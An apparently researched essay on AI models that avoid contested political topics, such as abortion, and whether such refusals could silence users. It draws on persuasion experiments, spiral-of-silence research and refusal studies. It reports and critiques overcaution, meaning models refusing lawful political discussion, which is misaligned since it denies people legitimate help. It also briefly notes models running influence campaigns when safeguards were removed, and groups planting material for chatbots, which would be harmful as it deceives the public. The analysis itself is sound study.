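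The regulator also checks the models' answers. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, which reports that audits focused on whether models gave "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, BaiChuan stopped using data sources that the regulator considered questionable, and other companies improved their filters for political and pornographic content. One law can therefore lead to avoidance at several layers, including data sources and filters.

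Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training text or weaker models could explain the refusals instead. Switching to English had only a small effect, which counts against the first explanation, and the models refused milder questions less often, which counts against the second. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused far less often than the later ones. This is only one model, and the study can't prove that the law caused the refusals. But the study's findings and the regulator's own reports of making companies change their systems make the law by far the most plausible main cause.

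### Chatbots can change how people vote

The strongest argument for restraint is that assistants are persuasive. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* describes two large experiments from December 2025 that measured how persuasive they are.

Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, had voters in the US, Canada and Poland rate candidates before and after talking with a chatbot told to promote one of them. Ahead of the 2024 US election, the chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical political adverts in earlier elections. The chatbot promoting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

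Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science*, tested persuasion on political issues instead of candidates, using 91,000 conversations with almost 77,000 people in the UK. They varied the model, its training and its instructions. Among people who initially disagreed, the version optimised hardest for persuasion shifted views by about 25 points. Training a model to persuade made more difference than making it larger, and tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

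Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and neither experiment measured actual votes. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, thinks the experiments probably underestimate the effects, because people use assistants repeatedly in daily life. But the effects could also be smaller outside the experiments, where people can close the app when a chatbot starts campaigning.

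Even an assistant that hasn't been told to win votes could affect an election, because it talks to a great many people. If it leans one way, the effect doesn't cancel out across those conversations, as the differing opinions of neighbours partly do. About 3% of US adults asked a chatbot for help choosing a candidate in 2026. If an assistant's lean changed the vote of one in fifty of them, that would be 3,000 votes in a state with 5 million voters. The one in fifty is a guess, but some races are decided by fewer than 3,000 votes.

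The experiments support withholding an opinion less than they first appear to. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the models persuade because they supply facts, or claims that sound like facts, and explain them clearly. An assistant could therefore sway a voter through its choice of facts, without naming a favourite. Declining to endorse anyone helps somewhat, but selecting evidence fairly matters more. Rand evidently doesn't think voters should avoid assistants. Before a local school board election, he uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked an AI system which candidates matched him best.

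### Assistants get election facts wrong

A simpler reason for caution is that assistants make errors. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers put real voter questions to seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which draws on NPR's reporting, 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

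Other tests found higher rates. In May, the research company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which error rates on basic information reached 48%. These rates aren't comparable, because a guide covering a whole ballot has many more places to go wrong than an answer about one deadline, but even the lowest would be alarming in a leaflet from an election office.

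Searching the web doesn't reliably fix this. In Anthropic's April tests, its models searched for current information on more than 90% of questions about the midterms, but Claude still did badly in October. Local races are especially hard because little reliable material exists about them. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) warns that hostile groups can exploit such gaps by planting material for chatbots to find.

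Most of these errors, though, concern facts such as when voter registration closes, which isn't a contested topic. They are a good reason to send voters to an official source, as Claude does with a banner linking to the nonpartisan service TurboVote, but not to avoid discussing abortion. A developer might still reasonably block questions about a little-known candidate if its assistant often invents that candidate's positions, at least until the developer can fix the problem.

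### Taking no side is different from refusing to discuss

An assistant may also protect people's independence by withholding its opinion. Users can come to rely on a system that has more information than they do on most subjects, and some would adopt its view on euthanasia without working through the question. A good teacher may hide how they vote for the same reason. But the teacher still teaches the subject, and students who never hear the arguments are less able to think for themselves.

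*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) offers some evidence that assistants can manage the same combination. It reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. People who used a chatbot designed to inform voters without taking sides rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party. These results are self-reported, but they count against the idea that an assistant must stay out of elections to keep voters' trust.

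The arguments for neutrality therefore don't justify silence. Because an assistant could persuade voters, it has reason to present evidence fairly, and respecting their independence is a reason not to withhold that evidence. Only silence removes the assistant's influence completely, because no selection of facts is perfectly fair. But a voter who gets no answer turns to adverts, partisan websites and friends, and these sources then have more influence, though most make less effort to be fair.

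Neutrality has its own problem, because a developer has to decide which questions are open. Someone who believes that abortion is murder, or that banning it violates a basic right, may find a balanced answer offensive. OpenAI conceded in its 2025 Spec that its models might stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong. Members of the public it asked to judge model answers agreed with its rules about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories (OpenAI). No policy on these subjects will satisfy everyone, but a user who dislikes a balanced answer can at least argue with what it says.

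Neutrality is no reason to refuse to write a persuasive post for a user, because the assistant isn't giving its own opinion, and OpenAI's 2025 rules told models to help. But an assistant that writes such posts could also let one person flood a debate with posts from invented people. When Anthropic removed its safeguards and had models run influence campaigns on their own, Claude Opus 4.7 and the company's Mythos Preview model completed more than half of the tasks. This risk is a good reason to stop fake accounts and mass production on any subject, but a much weaker reason to refuse help with one post about reparations. However, an assistant that sees only a single request may not be able to tell whether it is part of a campaign.

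## Do people fall silent when they think they are in the minority?

If assistants that avoid contested topics harm discussion, the harm would come later, when a user decides whether to raise a topic with another person. The spiral of silence is the best-known theory of that decision. It is an imperfect fit because it deals more with unpopular views than with unwelcome subjects, but fifty years of tests give a rough idea of how much people's speech depends on what they believe about those around them.

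### How the spiral is supposed to work

Noelle-Neumann ran a polling institute in Allensbach, West Germany, and her theory began with the country's 1965 election. AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence* recounts that the two main parties were level in voting intentions before the election, but voters' expectations about who would win swung sharply. She attributed this difference to a change in the opinion climate. She set out the theory in two articles in 1974 and then in a book, whose second edition, *The Spiral of Silence* (Noelle-Neumann, 1993), includes replies to her critics.

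Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory starts from the fear of isolation. According to *Spiral of Silence*, Griffin's textbook chapter on the theory, she relied heavily on the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after hearing a group of his confederates all give the same wrong answer. Most people went along with the group at least some of the time, though the right answer was obvious.

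Noelle-Neumann thought people constantly monitor which opinions are safe so they can avoid isolation, and are surprisingly good at it. She recommended asking people what most others think about an issue, and whether more or fewer will think so in a year. When the two answers favor different sides, the forecast has more influence on whether someone speaks. A person who thinks their side is ahead but shrinking may therefore be more guarded than one who thinks their side is behind but growing.

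People who feel outnumbered usually keep their opinion but stop voicing it. Their silence makes that opinion look less common to others, who are also judging what most people think. Griffin's example is the 1980 US presidential election, in which polls showed Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan level for two months. In his account, Carter's supporters sensed that Reagan was gaining, so they took the stickers off their cars and avoided arguments. Reagan's supporters stayed as loud as ever, which made Carter look weaker than he was and quietened more of his side. Eventually some waverers switched, and Reagan won in a landslide. This account fits what happened, but so does the simpler explanation that undecided voters made up their minds late.

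To measure willingness to speak, Noelle-Neumann's institute asked people to imagine spending five hours on a train or plane next to someone who starts talking about a subject such as abortion. It then asked whether they would like to talk with this person. A stranger on a train is a reasonable stand-in for the general public, since there is no friendship to protect. People who thought most others agreed with them were more willing to talk, and so were men, young adults and the better-off. According to Griffin, the law can also embolden people who feel outnumbered, as the US Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling did for women who had kept quiet about supporting abortion rights. So people may take cues about what they can say from institutions as well as neighbours, although a chatbot has less authority than a supreme court.

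### Do assistants work like the mass media?

Nobody can observe a whole country directly, so Noelle-Neumann thought the mass media, especially television, played a large part in the process. She thought television was powerful because it was everywhere, repeated itself constantly and offered a single point of view. Television viewers had much less choice than newspaper readers, who could pick a paper they agreed with. She also argued that the media give people the words to defend a position, and that people who never hear their own view expressed tend to fall silent. She said she had never found a spiral of silence that ran against the tone of the media.

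Assistants are not everywhere in this sense, at least not yet. Only 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes. *Social Media and the ‘Spiral of Silence’* (Hampton, Rainie and colleagues, 2014), a Pew study, found that 58% had heard something on television or radio about Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks on government surveillance. Television also raises subjects that viewers haven't asked about. An assistant mostly responds to questions, so someone who finds abortion awkward can avoid ever mentioning it. Television viewers could also assume that their neighbours had seen the same bulletin, but a user doesn't know what the neighbours' assistant told them, or whether they asked it anything.

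Assistants also differ from one another. In the audits described earlier, some models nearly always withheld a view on abortion and others rarely did. Someone who uses only one assistant won't notice this difference and may hear much the same thing every time. That person could experience both the repetition and the uniformity, but only by asking often, and few people ask about politics that often.

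The theory fits China better. All domestic assistants there operate under the same law, and the press and social media face similar controls. An assistant's refusal to discuss Tiananmen matches the silence users meet everywhere else, so the assistant probably adds little, since users already had plenty of warning.

Assistants mostly help people find words for unpopular views. Most leading models supply arguments for controversial views on request, so someone with an unpopular opinion can get a decent defence of it in seconds, which television never offered. There is experimental evidence that people find it easier to dissent when they have a reason to give. Assistants fail to provide this help mainly when they refuse to write something persuasive or when the subject is one that the Chinese government censors.

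### How strong is the effect?

In 1997 Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 studies that compared how much support people thought their opinion had with how willing they said they were to voice it. The average correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Griffin calls this minuscule. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski did the same with 66 studies and more than 27,000 people in *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018). They found a correlation of 0.10, which was no weaker online than offline.

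A correlation of 0.1 means that perceived support statistically accounts for about 1% (0.1 squared) of the variation in people's willingness to speak. The other 99% comes from factors such as personality and interest in the subject, and from measurement error.

A correlation of 0.1 is small but not quite negligible. Suppose that in a group of 200 people, 100 think their side is in the majority and 100, on the other side, think they are in the minority. If half of the 200 speak up, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55 of the speakers would come from the first side and 45 from the second, so a listener would hear a 55–45 split in a group that is evenly divided. Whether that tilt grows or dies out depends on how listeners react, which can be studied with models of whole populations.

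The small correlation counts more heavily against the worry about assistants, because the effects at each step multiply. Suppose an assistant's avoidance lowered a user's sense of how much support a view has by a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be a respectable effect for a chatbot. If the correlation of 0.1 between perceived support and willingness to speak is entirely causal, the user's willingness to speak would fall by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. In a group where half the people would otherwise speak up, about one person in a hundred would go quiet. The fifth is an invented figure, but it would have to be several times larger for anyone to notice the difference in a small group, such as at a dinner table.

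And the correlation may not be entirely causal. People who talk a lot about politics may find out that others agree with them, or may seek out friends who do, and either would produce a correlation without anyone falling silent. In *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, Matthes interviewed the same people three times about unemployment and found that changes in how they perceived the opinion climate accompanied changes in how much they voiced their opinions. Fixed traits such as shyness therefore probably don't explain the whole correlation, but the study doesn't establish which change came first.

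### Evidence from social media

The Pew study of the Snowden story is the best-known test of whether the opinions people see online affect what they say in person. Hampton and colleagues surveyed 1,801 US adults in August and September 2013. Americans were divided over whether the leaks served the public interest, so people could not safely assume that everyone agreed with them. Of those surveyed, 86% were willing to discuss government surveillance in at least one face-to-face setting, such as a family dinner or a public meeting. People were much more guarded online: among those who used Facebook or Twitter, just 42% said they would post about the subject there.

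The odds that someone would join a conversation at work were 2.92 times as high if they thought their colleagues agreed with them. The ratio was 1.90 for a family dinner and 1.42 for a restaurant with friends. Odds are the chance of speaking divided by the chance of not speaking, so these ratios make the effects look larger than they are. If half of the people who didn't sense agreement would join in, about 74% of those who sensed it would do so at work, 66% with family and 59% with friends. The effect with friends is roughly what a correlation of 0.1 would produce. The effect at work is much larger, perhaps because colleagues can do more damage to someone's life than friends would.

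Regular Facebook users were less willing than other people to voice their opinion to friends at a restaurant. Their odds of being willing were about half as high, or 0.74 times as high if they felt that their Facebook network agreed with them. Hampton and colleagues suggest that people who had watched others get ridiculed online might have become more careful in person, but say their data can't show this. If they are right, this is a precedent for what people fear from assistants. But a Facebook feed shows people what their acquaintances think and how they treat dissenters, which an assistant's refusal doesn't.

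In the same survey, people who felt they knew a lot about the issue were more willing to join a conversation about it. This gives some support to the other route, in which people lack arguments they would have used. An assistant that leaves someone feeling ignorant could therefore make them quieter without telling them anything about what others think.

A more recent study, *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026), examined the opinions that people keep off Reddit. It surveyed 58 active members of twelve political communities on the site about contentious topics. GPT-4 proposed the topics, and community members confirmed that they were relevant to their communities. When people thought their view was in the minority, they said they were likely to post it 27.9% of the time.

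The 72.1% figure overstates the spiral, because people also keep many popular opinions to themselves. The paper gives the share of views likely to be posted, when people thought they were in the majority, as 47.2% in one place and 52.8% in another. Either way, about half went unspoken. Thinking they are in the minority therefore adds 19 to 25 percentage points to people's silence, and ordinary reluctance to post accounts for the rest.

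People were less likely to upvote their own view on Reddit when they thought it was unpopular (65.4% against 83.0%), a gap nearly as wide as the one for posting. Upvotes are anonymous, so fear of isolation shouldn't affect them much. Much of the upvoting gap seems to come from other differences, such as how strongly people held each view. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted for these, the gap was 0.22 points on a seven-point scale for upvoting and 0.76 for posting, which better fits the idea that fear of isolation keeps people quiet.

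People were more likely to keep unpopular views to themselves in communities whose moderators removed more posts. The researchers had expected strict moderation to make people feel safe enough to voice those views. The result may be because users often don't know why a post was removed and assume that moderators objected to its opinion. The study covered only twelve communities, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It also covered only unpopular views on acceptable topics, because the researchers deliberately left out anything that members thought the community shouldn't discuss. A study of assistants would need to include those subjects.

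### Would people do what they say?

In most of this research, people say what they would do in an imagined situation. Someone who tells an interviewer that they would happily discuss abortion with a stranger may read a newspaper instead when a real stranger sits down. Glynn and her colleagues concluded from their own weak result that hypothetical answers may not match behavior, and they called for studies of actual speech.

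In 2001, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues asked people about genetic engineering and then invited them to a real group discussion of its pros and cons. They also measured fear of isolation instead of assuming it. Griffin reports that perceived public opinion predicted willingness to speak much better in this study than in the 17 earlier ones. Defenders of the theory can argue that earlier studies understated the effect by asking hypothetical questions, although one study of one topic is weak evidence for that.

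In *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019) measured outspokenness by whether people had signed a petition, displayed a campaign badge or joined a demonstration in the past year. They used surveys of 195,194 people in 15 European countries from 2002 to 2016. If the rise of nationalist parties had changed the opinion climate, supporters of immigration should have become less outspoken. They did in France and Switzerland, but became more outspoken in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the UK. In Ireland, opponents of immigration became slightly more outspoken, and the other eight countries showed no clear change.

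Thurre and colleagues count a shift in either direction as a possible spiral, because the surveys have no data on which side people thought was winning. That makes the theory very hard to disprove. In a full spiral, one side should get louder while the other gets quieter, and this happened only in Germany. Supporters of immigration there became louder and opponents quieter, but supporters of the European Union became quieter and opponents louder. The surveys also didn't record what the petitions and demonstrations were about, so some of the people counted as speaking out may have been protesting about something unrelated.

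Thurre and colleagues argue that earlier studies found small effects partly because they measured a process that unfolds over years at only one point in time. This criticism is fair, but their own results are mixed, so it isn't clear that better timing strengthens the evidence for the theory.

### Who goes quiet, and with whom

Some people speak however outnumbered they are. Noelle-Neumann recognised two such groups, a "hard core" who have already lost so much standing that they risk nothing more and an "avant-garde" who believe they are ahead of their time. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici thought she had added them to cover cases where the theory failed. *A Spiral of Silence for Some* (Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer, 2010) tested a version of this idea by measuring how certain people were of their opinions. The opinion climate affected willingness to speak among people with low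 or moderate certainty, but not among those who were very sure. If people tend to consult an AI assistant about subjects on which they haven't made up their minds, they may be more susceptible than average to the opinion climate on those subjects.

Critics also doubt that fear of isolation explains the silence. People may be shy or bored, or may not want to embarrass someone they like. Gibson (2025), in *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind*, cites experiments by the political scientists Taylor Carlson and Jaime Settle, in which people decided whether to give their true opinion in an imagined discussion. Expecting disagreement affected that decision more than any other factor tested. But when people described conversations they had avoided, they often said they wanted to protect a relationship. Whether someone held back out of fear or kindness makes little difference to the listener, but it matters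 more for predicting what an assistant could do, because a chatbot's refusal to discuss a topic gives people no new reason to protect their relationships.

Gibson describes the spiral differently from Noelle-Neumann. In *Self-censorship and the ‘spiral of silence’* (Gibson, 2025), it begins when someone voices a view and an aggressive minority attacks them for it, perhaps by ending friendships or staying away from Thanksgiving dinner. The speaker learns to keep quiet next time. If people mostly learn silence from punishment, an assistant should have little effect on what they feel able to say, because the worst it can do is decline to discuss a topic.

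A further objection is that national opinion matters less than the opinions of friends and family. Griffin gives the example of devout churchgoers who would fear their congregation's reaction if they supported abortion rights, even though most Americans share that view. Patricia Moy and colleagues found in 2001 that people's willingness to speak about affirmative action was most closely linked to what they thought their family and friends believed.

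The 2018 meta-analysis supports this objection only in part. On average, it made no difference whether people were judging the opinions of the whole country or of those close to them. But the correlation rose to 0.34 when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues they experience directly, such as unemployment in their own town. In the example of 200 people, 67 of the 100 speakers would then be people who felt they were in the majority.

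These are the conversations that people worry assistants will discourage, so the larger figure strengthens the case for worrying. However, people learn what their relatives think over many years, and a chatbot's refusal can't add much to that. In the Snowden survey, only 4% of people with a partner couldn't say whether their partner agreed with them, compared with 19% for colleagues and 37% for neighbours. The figure for neighbours casts some doubt on Noelle-Neumann's idea that people can sense the climate of opinion. If assistants influence what people think others will accept, they probably do so most when people have to guess what others think.

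### How many people say they hold back

In 1954, during the anti-communist campaigns of the McCarthy era, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked Americans whether they felt "as free to speak your mind as you used to". Only 13% said they felt less free. By 2020, the figure was 46%. Gibson and Sutherland, in *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, link the rise to growing hostility between supporters of the two main parties. Self-censorship and hostility rose together over the decades, though Gibson notes that people who are more hostile to the other side are no more likely to censor themselves. He thinks self-censorship depends on how polarised the environment is rather than how polarised the individual is.

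Other surveys give similar or higher figures. Claremont McKenna College reproduces a result from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech group, gives one from the think tank Populace in *Commitment to democracy doesn’t end at the ballot box*. Calvert (2025) discusses a survey for the Freedom Forum in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, and the advocacy group The Steady State describes a poll it commissioned in *Afraid to Speak, Afraid for Democracy*.

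| Survey | What people reported | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson and Sutherland, 2020 | Feeling less free to speak their minds than they used to | 46% |
| Cato Institute, 2020 | Not saying things they believe because others might find them offensive | 62% |
| Gibson, 2022 | Some worry about giving political views to immediate family | 45% |
| Gibson, 2022 | Some worry about giving political views to close friends | 49% |
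| Gibson, 2022 | Some worry about giving political views publicly in their community | 62% |
| Populace, 2024 | Censoring themselves for fear of offending others | 61% |
| Freedom Forum, August 2025 | Being afraid to speak freely | 65% |
| The Steady State, May 2026 | Hesitating to express political views because of the consequences | 54% |

These figures can't be read as a trend, because each organisation asked a different question. They also measure worry more than silence. Gibson counted anyone who was at all worried, and a slightly worried person may speak anyway. In the Snowden survey, 75% said they would be willing to join in if surveillance came up at a family dinner. That survey was nine years earlier and covered a single issue, but many people are presumably willing to speak even though they are worried.

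Because Stouffer's question asks people to compare themselves with their own past, someone who never felt free to speak can truthfully report no change. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, adds that people will understand a phrase like "free to speak your mind" differently. The 13% figure comes from a time of blacklists and loyalty oaths, which suggests that the question measures something other than how much repression there is.

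Answers about free speech can also follow party politics. FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026) found in January that 73% of Americans thought people's ability to express their views was heading in the wrong direction. Someone can believe this about the country without ever holding back their own views. Reason (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans swapped roles as optimists and pessimists on this question when the Trump administration took office in January 2025, which is too sudden to reflect a change in most people's own conversations.

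Even so, the long-run rise in self-censorship is probably real. Gibson compared surveys from 1987 and 2022 that asked whether people felt free to express themselves in five settings, from family to the wider community. The share who felt free in all five fell from 72.0% to 23.5%. The wording changed between the two surveys, which could explain part of the fall but hardly all of it. In Germany, the share who felt they could freely express their political opinion fell from 83% in 1971 to 45% in 2021.

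Assistants can't have caused the self-censorship in Gibson's survey, which he ran in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The survey is therefore a useful baseline, and asking the same questions again would show whether people have become more worried since. Working out whether assistants were responsible would be much harder, partly because of age. The Freedom Forum found that 82% of Generation Z don't speak freely, compared with 58% of baby boomers, and Gibson found more self-censorship among the young even before ChatGPT. Young adults are also the heaviest users of chatbots, so a simple comparison would find more self-censorship among chatbot users even if assistants had no effect.

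## Do people read an assistant's refusal as a sign of what is acceptable?

An assistant's avoidance can start a spiral of silence only if it changes what users believe others think. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether it does.

Some recent experiments are related to this question but don't test it directly. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,982 people talked with a chatbot and then said how willing they were to discuss politics in future. The researchers varied which political side the chatbot represented and whether it agreed with the participant, but it never avoided the subject. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots made 53 people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and that the effect was larger two weeks later. Those chatbots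 were instructed to persuade, and participants gave their own judgements, not their estimates of what other people would think.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people saw ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, sometimes with an argument and sometimes without. The advice swayed them in both cases, so they can't have been responding only to the reasoning. If advice without an argument can signal what is acceptable, an unexplained refusal might too, though it gives people no verdict to follow.

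### Experiments with a robot

The closest experiments on refusal used videos of Pepper, a talking humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 Americans a person telling Pepper either to inspect a laboratory computer or to knock it over. Pepper asked which of two computers the person meant. People who saw the exchange about knocking one over then rated doing so as more permissible than before. Their ratings rose by about one standard deviation compared with the other group, a large effect. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, or simply hearing the idea again, could have caused some of the rise.

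In Jackson and Williams's *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), 80 people watched someone ask a robot, Pepper, to steal a cash box. Pepper either asked which box or refused, saying that stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated it less permissible for the robot to comply. The Bayes factor was 18.7, meaning the data were 18.7 times as likely if the refusal lowered the ratings as if it made no difference.

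Everyone in that experiment saw a response from Pepper before rating the theft, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm against stealing, or the question about which box may have weakened it. The computer experiment makes the second explanation quite plausible. The refusal had a much larger effect on what the same 80 people thought the robot believed (a Bayes factor above 12,000) than on their own ratings of the theft.

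Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, varied how the robot Pepper objected to a request. A student playing Battleship asked Pepper either for a hint or to check whether there was money in an absent opponent's wallet. Pepper either questioned the request gently ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or scolded the student. The 58 participants judged the wallet request far less permissible than the hint, but whether Pepper was gentle or harsh made no difference to those judgements.

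The hint is the closest thing in these experiments to a contested topic. In earlier tests, people who hadn't seen Pepper respond were spread fairly evenly between thinking a hint permissible and impermissible. That left plenty of room for a scolding to shift opinion further than a gentle question did, but apparently it didn't. Both responses expressed disapproval, though, so they could have shifted opinion equally. Ruling that out would require a group that saw no response.

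All these experiments measured what participants themselves thought a robot should do, and society is not divided over theft. As far as the results carry over, they suggest that an apparent willingness to do something weakens a norm against it more reliably than a refusal strengthens one. An assistant that discusses abortion freely might then make the subject seem more acceptable, while one that refuses might leave the user's impression roughly unchanged. Avoidance would still do some harm by missing a chance to make people more comfortable with the subject, but this is milder than teaching them that it is off limits.

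### Where people get their sense of norms

In *Norm perception as a vehicle for social change* (2016), the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck describe three sources of people's impressions of norms: the behavior of individuals around them, summaries of what a group does or thinks, and signals from institutions. A new employee who wonders whether colleagues discuss politics might listen at lunch, read a staff survey or look at the company handbook. The impressions people form this way rarely match how others behave, which makes pluralistic ignorance possible.

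People also keep revising these impressions. In *Social change via social norms*, Prentice and Paluck describe a hotel guest deciding whether to reuse a towel. The guest may notice piles of used towels leaving other rooms, or ask a friend staying at the same hotel. An assistant's refusal would likewise be one observation among many, and most people have talked about politics far more with other people than with a chatbot.

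The best evidence that a signal from an institution can change perceived norms comes from research on the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck studied reactions in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), starting with an experiment before the ruling. More than 1,600 people read one of two versions of an article about the case, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who read that the Court would probably rule in favour of gay marriage thought public support for it was higher than did those who read the opposite. They also became more supportive themselves.

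Tankard and Paluck then followed 1,063 people through the real ruling, questioning them five times between March and late July 2015. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans were more supportive of gay marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed. Everyone in this part of the study lived through the same ruling, so press coverage or friends' reactions may have caused some of the shift. The experiment helps separate the ruling's effect from these influences, because only the article differed between its two groups. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, Paluck's research group summarises its work on several rulings similarly, saying that personal opinions do not change but impressions of other people's opinions do, sometimes dramatically.

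The worry about assistants depends on this combination. A user could keep their opinion on abortion but come away thinking that others don't want to hear about it. Companies may also be able to send such signals. In a randomised experiment with 3,627 Americans, statements about climate change from scientific and business sources changed people's impressions of what others were doing about it.

But a court ruling is probably much more powerful than a refusal. The ruling was national news and took a side, which gave people a reason to think that side was gaining, while a refusal is private and doesn't show which view is winning. Tankard and Paluck also measured only how much support people thought a policy had, not whether people thought they could bring it up at dinner.

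### Is an assistant an institution, a peer or a tool?

An assistant could fit any of Tankard and Paluck's three sources of information about norms. It talks like an individual. It has learned from a large amount of human writing, so a user might treat its answers as a summary of what people think. It also resembles an institution, because a company runs it under a published policy.

Research on computers long supported the view that people treat them like peers. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe three decades of work built on the idea that people treat computers as social actors, for example by being polite to them. They argue that language models have complicated this, because people now give assistants blunter commands than they would give a person. They describe an experiment by Tey and colleagues in which the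 researchers told participants they were talking to either an AI or a human called Alex, though everyone talked to the same GPT-4 model. People who thought they were talking to an AI were more demanding and less warm, which suggests that people don't see assistants simply as peers.

People who see an assistant as a tool have the least reason to learn anything about their neighbours from a refusal, but they may still learn what to use the tool for. *Tailored to you* (2026) measured norms about chatbots before and after people used one. Participants whose chatbot had a memory ended up slightly less inclined than a control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is generally acceptable (a difference of 0.23 standard deviations). So using a chatbot can shift people's views about what chatbots are for. Someone whose assistant refuses to discuss religion might learn not to ask ChatGPT about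 it, and could become more likely to ask a friend.

The comparison with an institution is the most worrying, because institutions can change what people think others accept without changing anyone's own views. But an institution's position is evidence of other people's views only if the institution represents those people or knows what they think. A court has some claim to do so, but OpenAI's users may doubt that the company does. A user who thinks OpenAI is out of touch could completely discount its refusals as evidence of what other people accept.

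### How assistants word their refusals

The reason an assistant gives for refusing affects who seems responsible: the assistant if it says it lacks the ability, the company if it cites a policy, or the person who asked if it says the request is wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, used these distinctions to classify how 16 models responded to 200 harmful prompts. The models declined in 77% of their 3,200 responses.

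| Reason given | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The assistant's rules or policies | 6% |
| Lack of ability | 1% |

An AI model did most of the classifying, and it agreed with human coders on the reason about 94% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, a much older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. The refusals were also blunt. None of the models hedged to any measurable extent, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2026 apologised in at most 4% of refusals, compared with more than 90% for their models from early 2024. However, 55% of refusals came with an offer to help with something else, and 39% included a substantive alternative.

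Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, looked more closely at the language of refusals. Chatbots apologised, then moralised, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". The apologies suggest that she studied earlier models than most of those in Li and colleagues' test. The phrase "not appropriate" is relevant to norms because it doesn't specify who finds the request inappropriate. It sounds like a report of what people in general think, whereas "I won't discuss this" describes the assistant.

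These findings may not apply to contested topics. Li and colleagues chose prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, such as a request for a tutorial on paralysing someone with a knife. Nearly everyone already thinks that is wrong, so they learn nothing new when an assistant says so. On politics, assistants often give a different kind of reason. In the audits described earlier, Claude said that its refusal to write a flyer against President Erdogan applied to all political figures, and Gemma said under pressure that the abortion question had no objective answer. Neither reason implies that the user did anything wrong. Gemma's also implies that many people disagree about abortion, which is different from calling the subject taboo.

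A model is most likely to use moralising language about a lawful topic when it mistakes an angry but legal request for a harmful one. It presumably then refuses in the same words it would use for a harmful request. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

### How users react

People mostly dislike refusals, which is some evidence about how they read them. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the US to rate 3,840 responses to everyday questions such as "How do vaccines work?". Each participant imagined having an innocent motive for some questions and a malicious one for others. The responses ranged from a full answer to a flat refusal. Participants rated, among other things, how ethically appropriate each response was on a scale from 1 to 7.

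| Response | Average rating for appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.0 |
| Vague or partial answer | 5.3 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 4.5 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 4.3 |
| Flat refusal | 3.6 |

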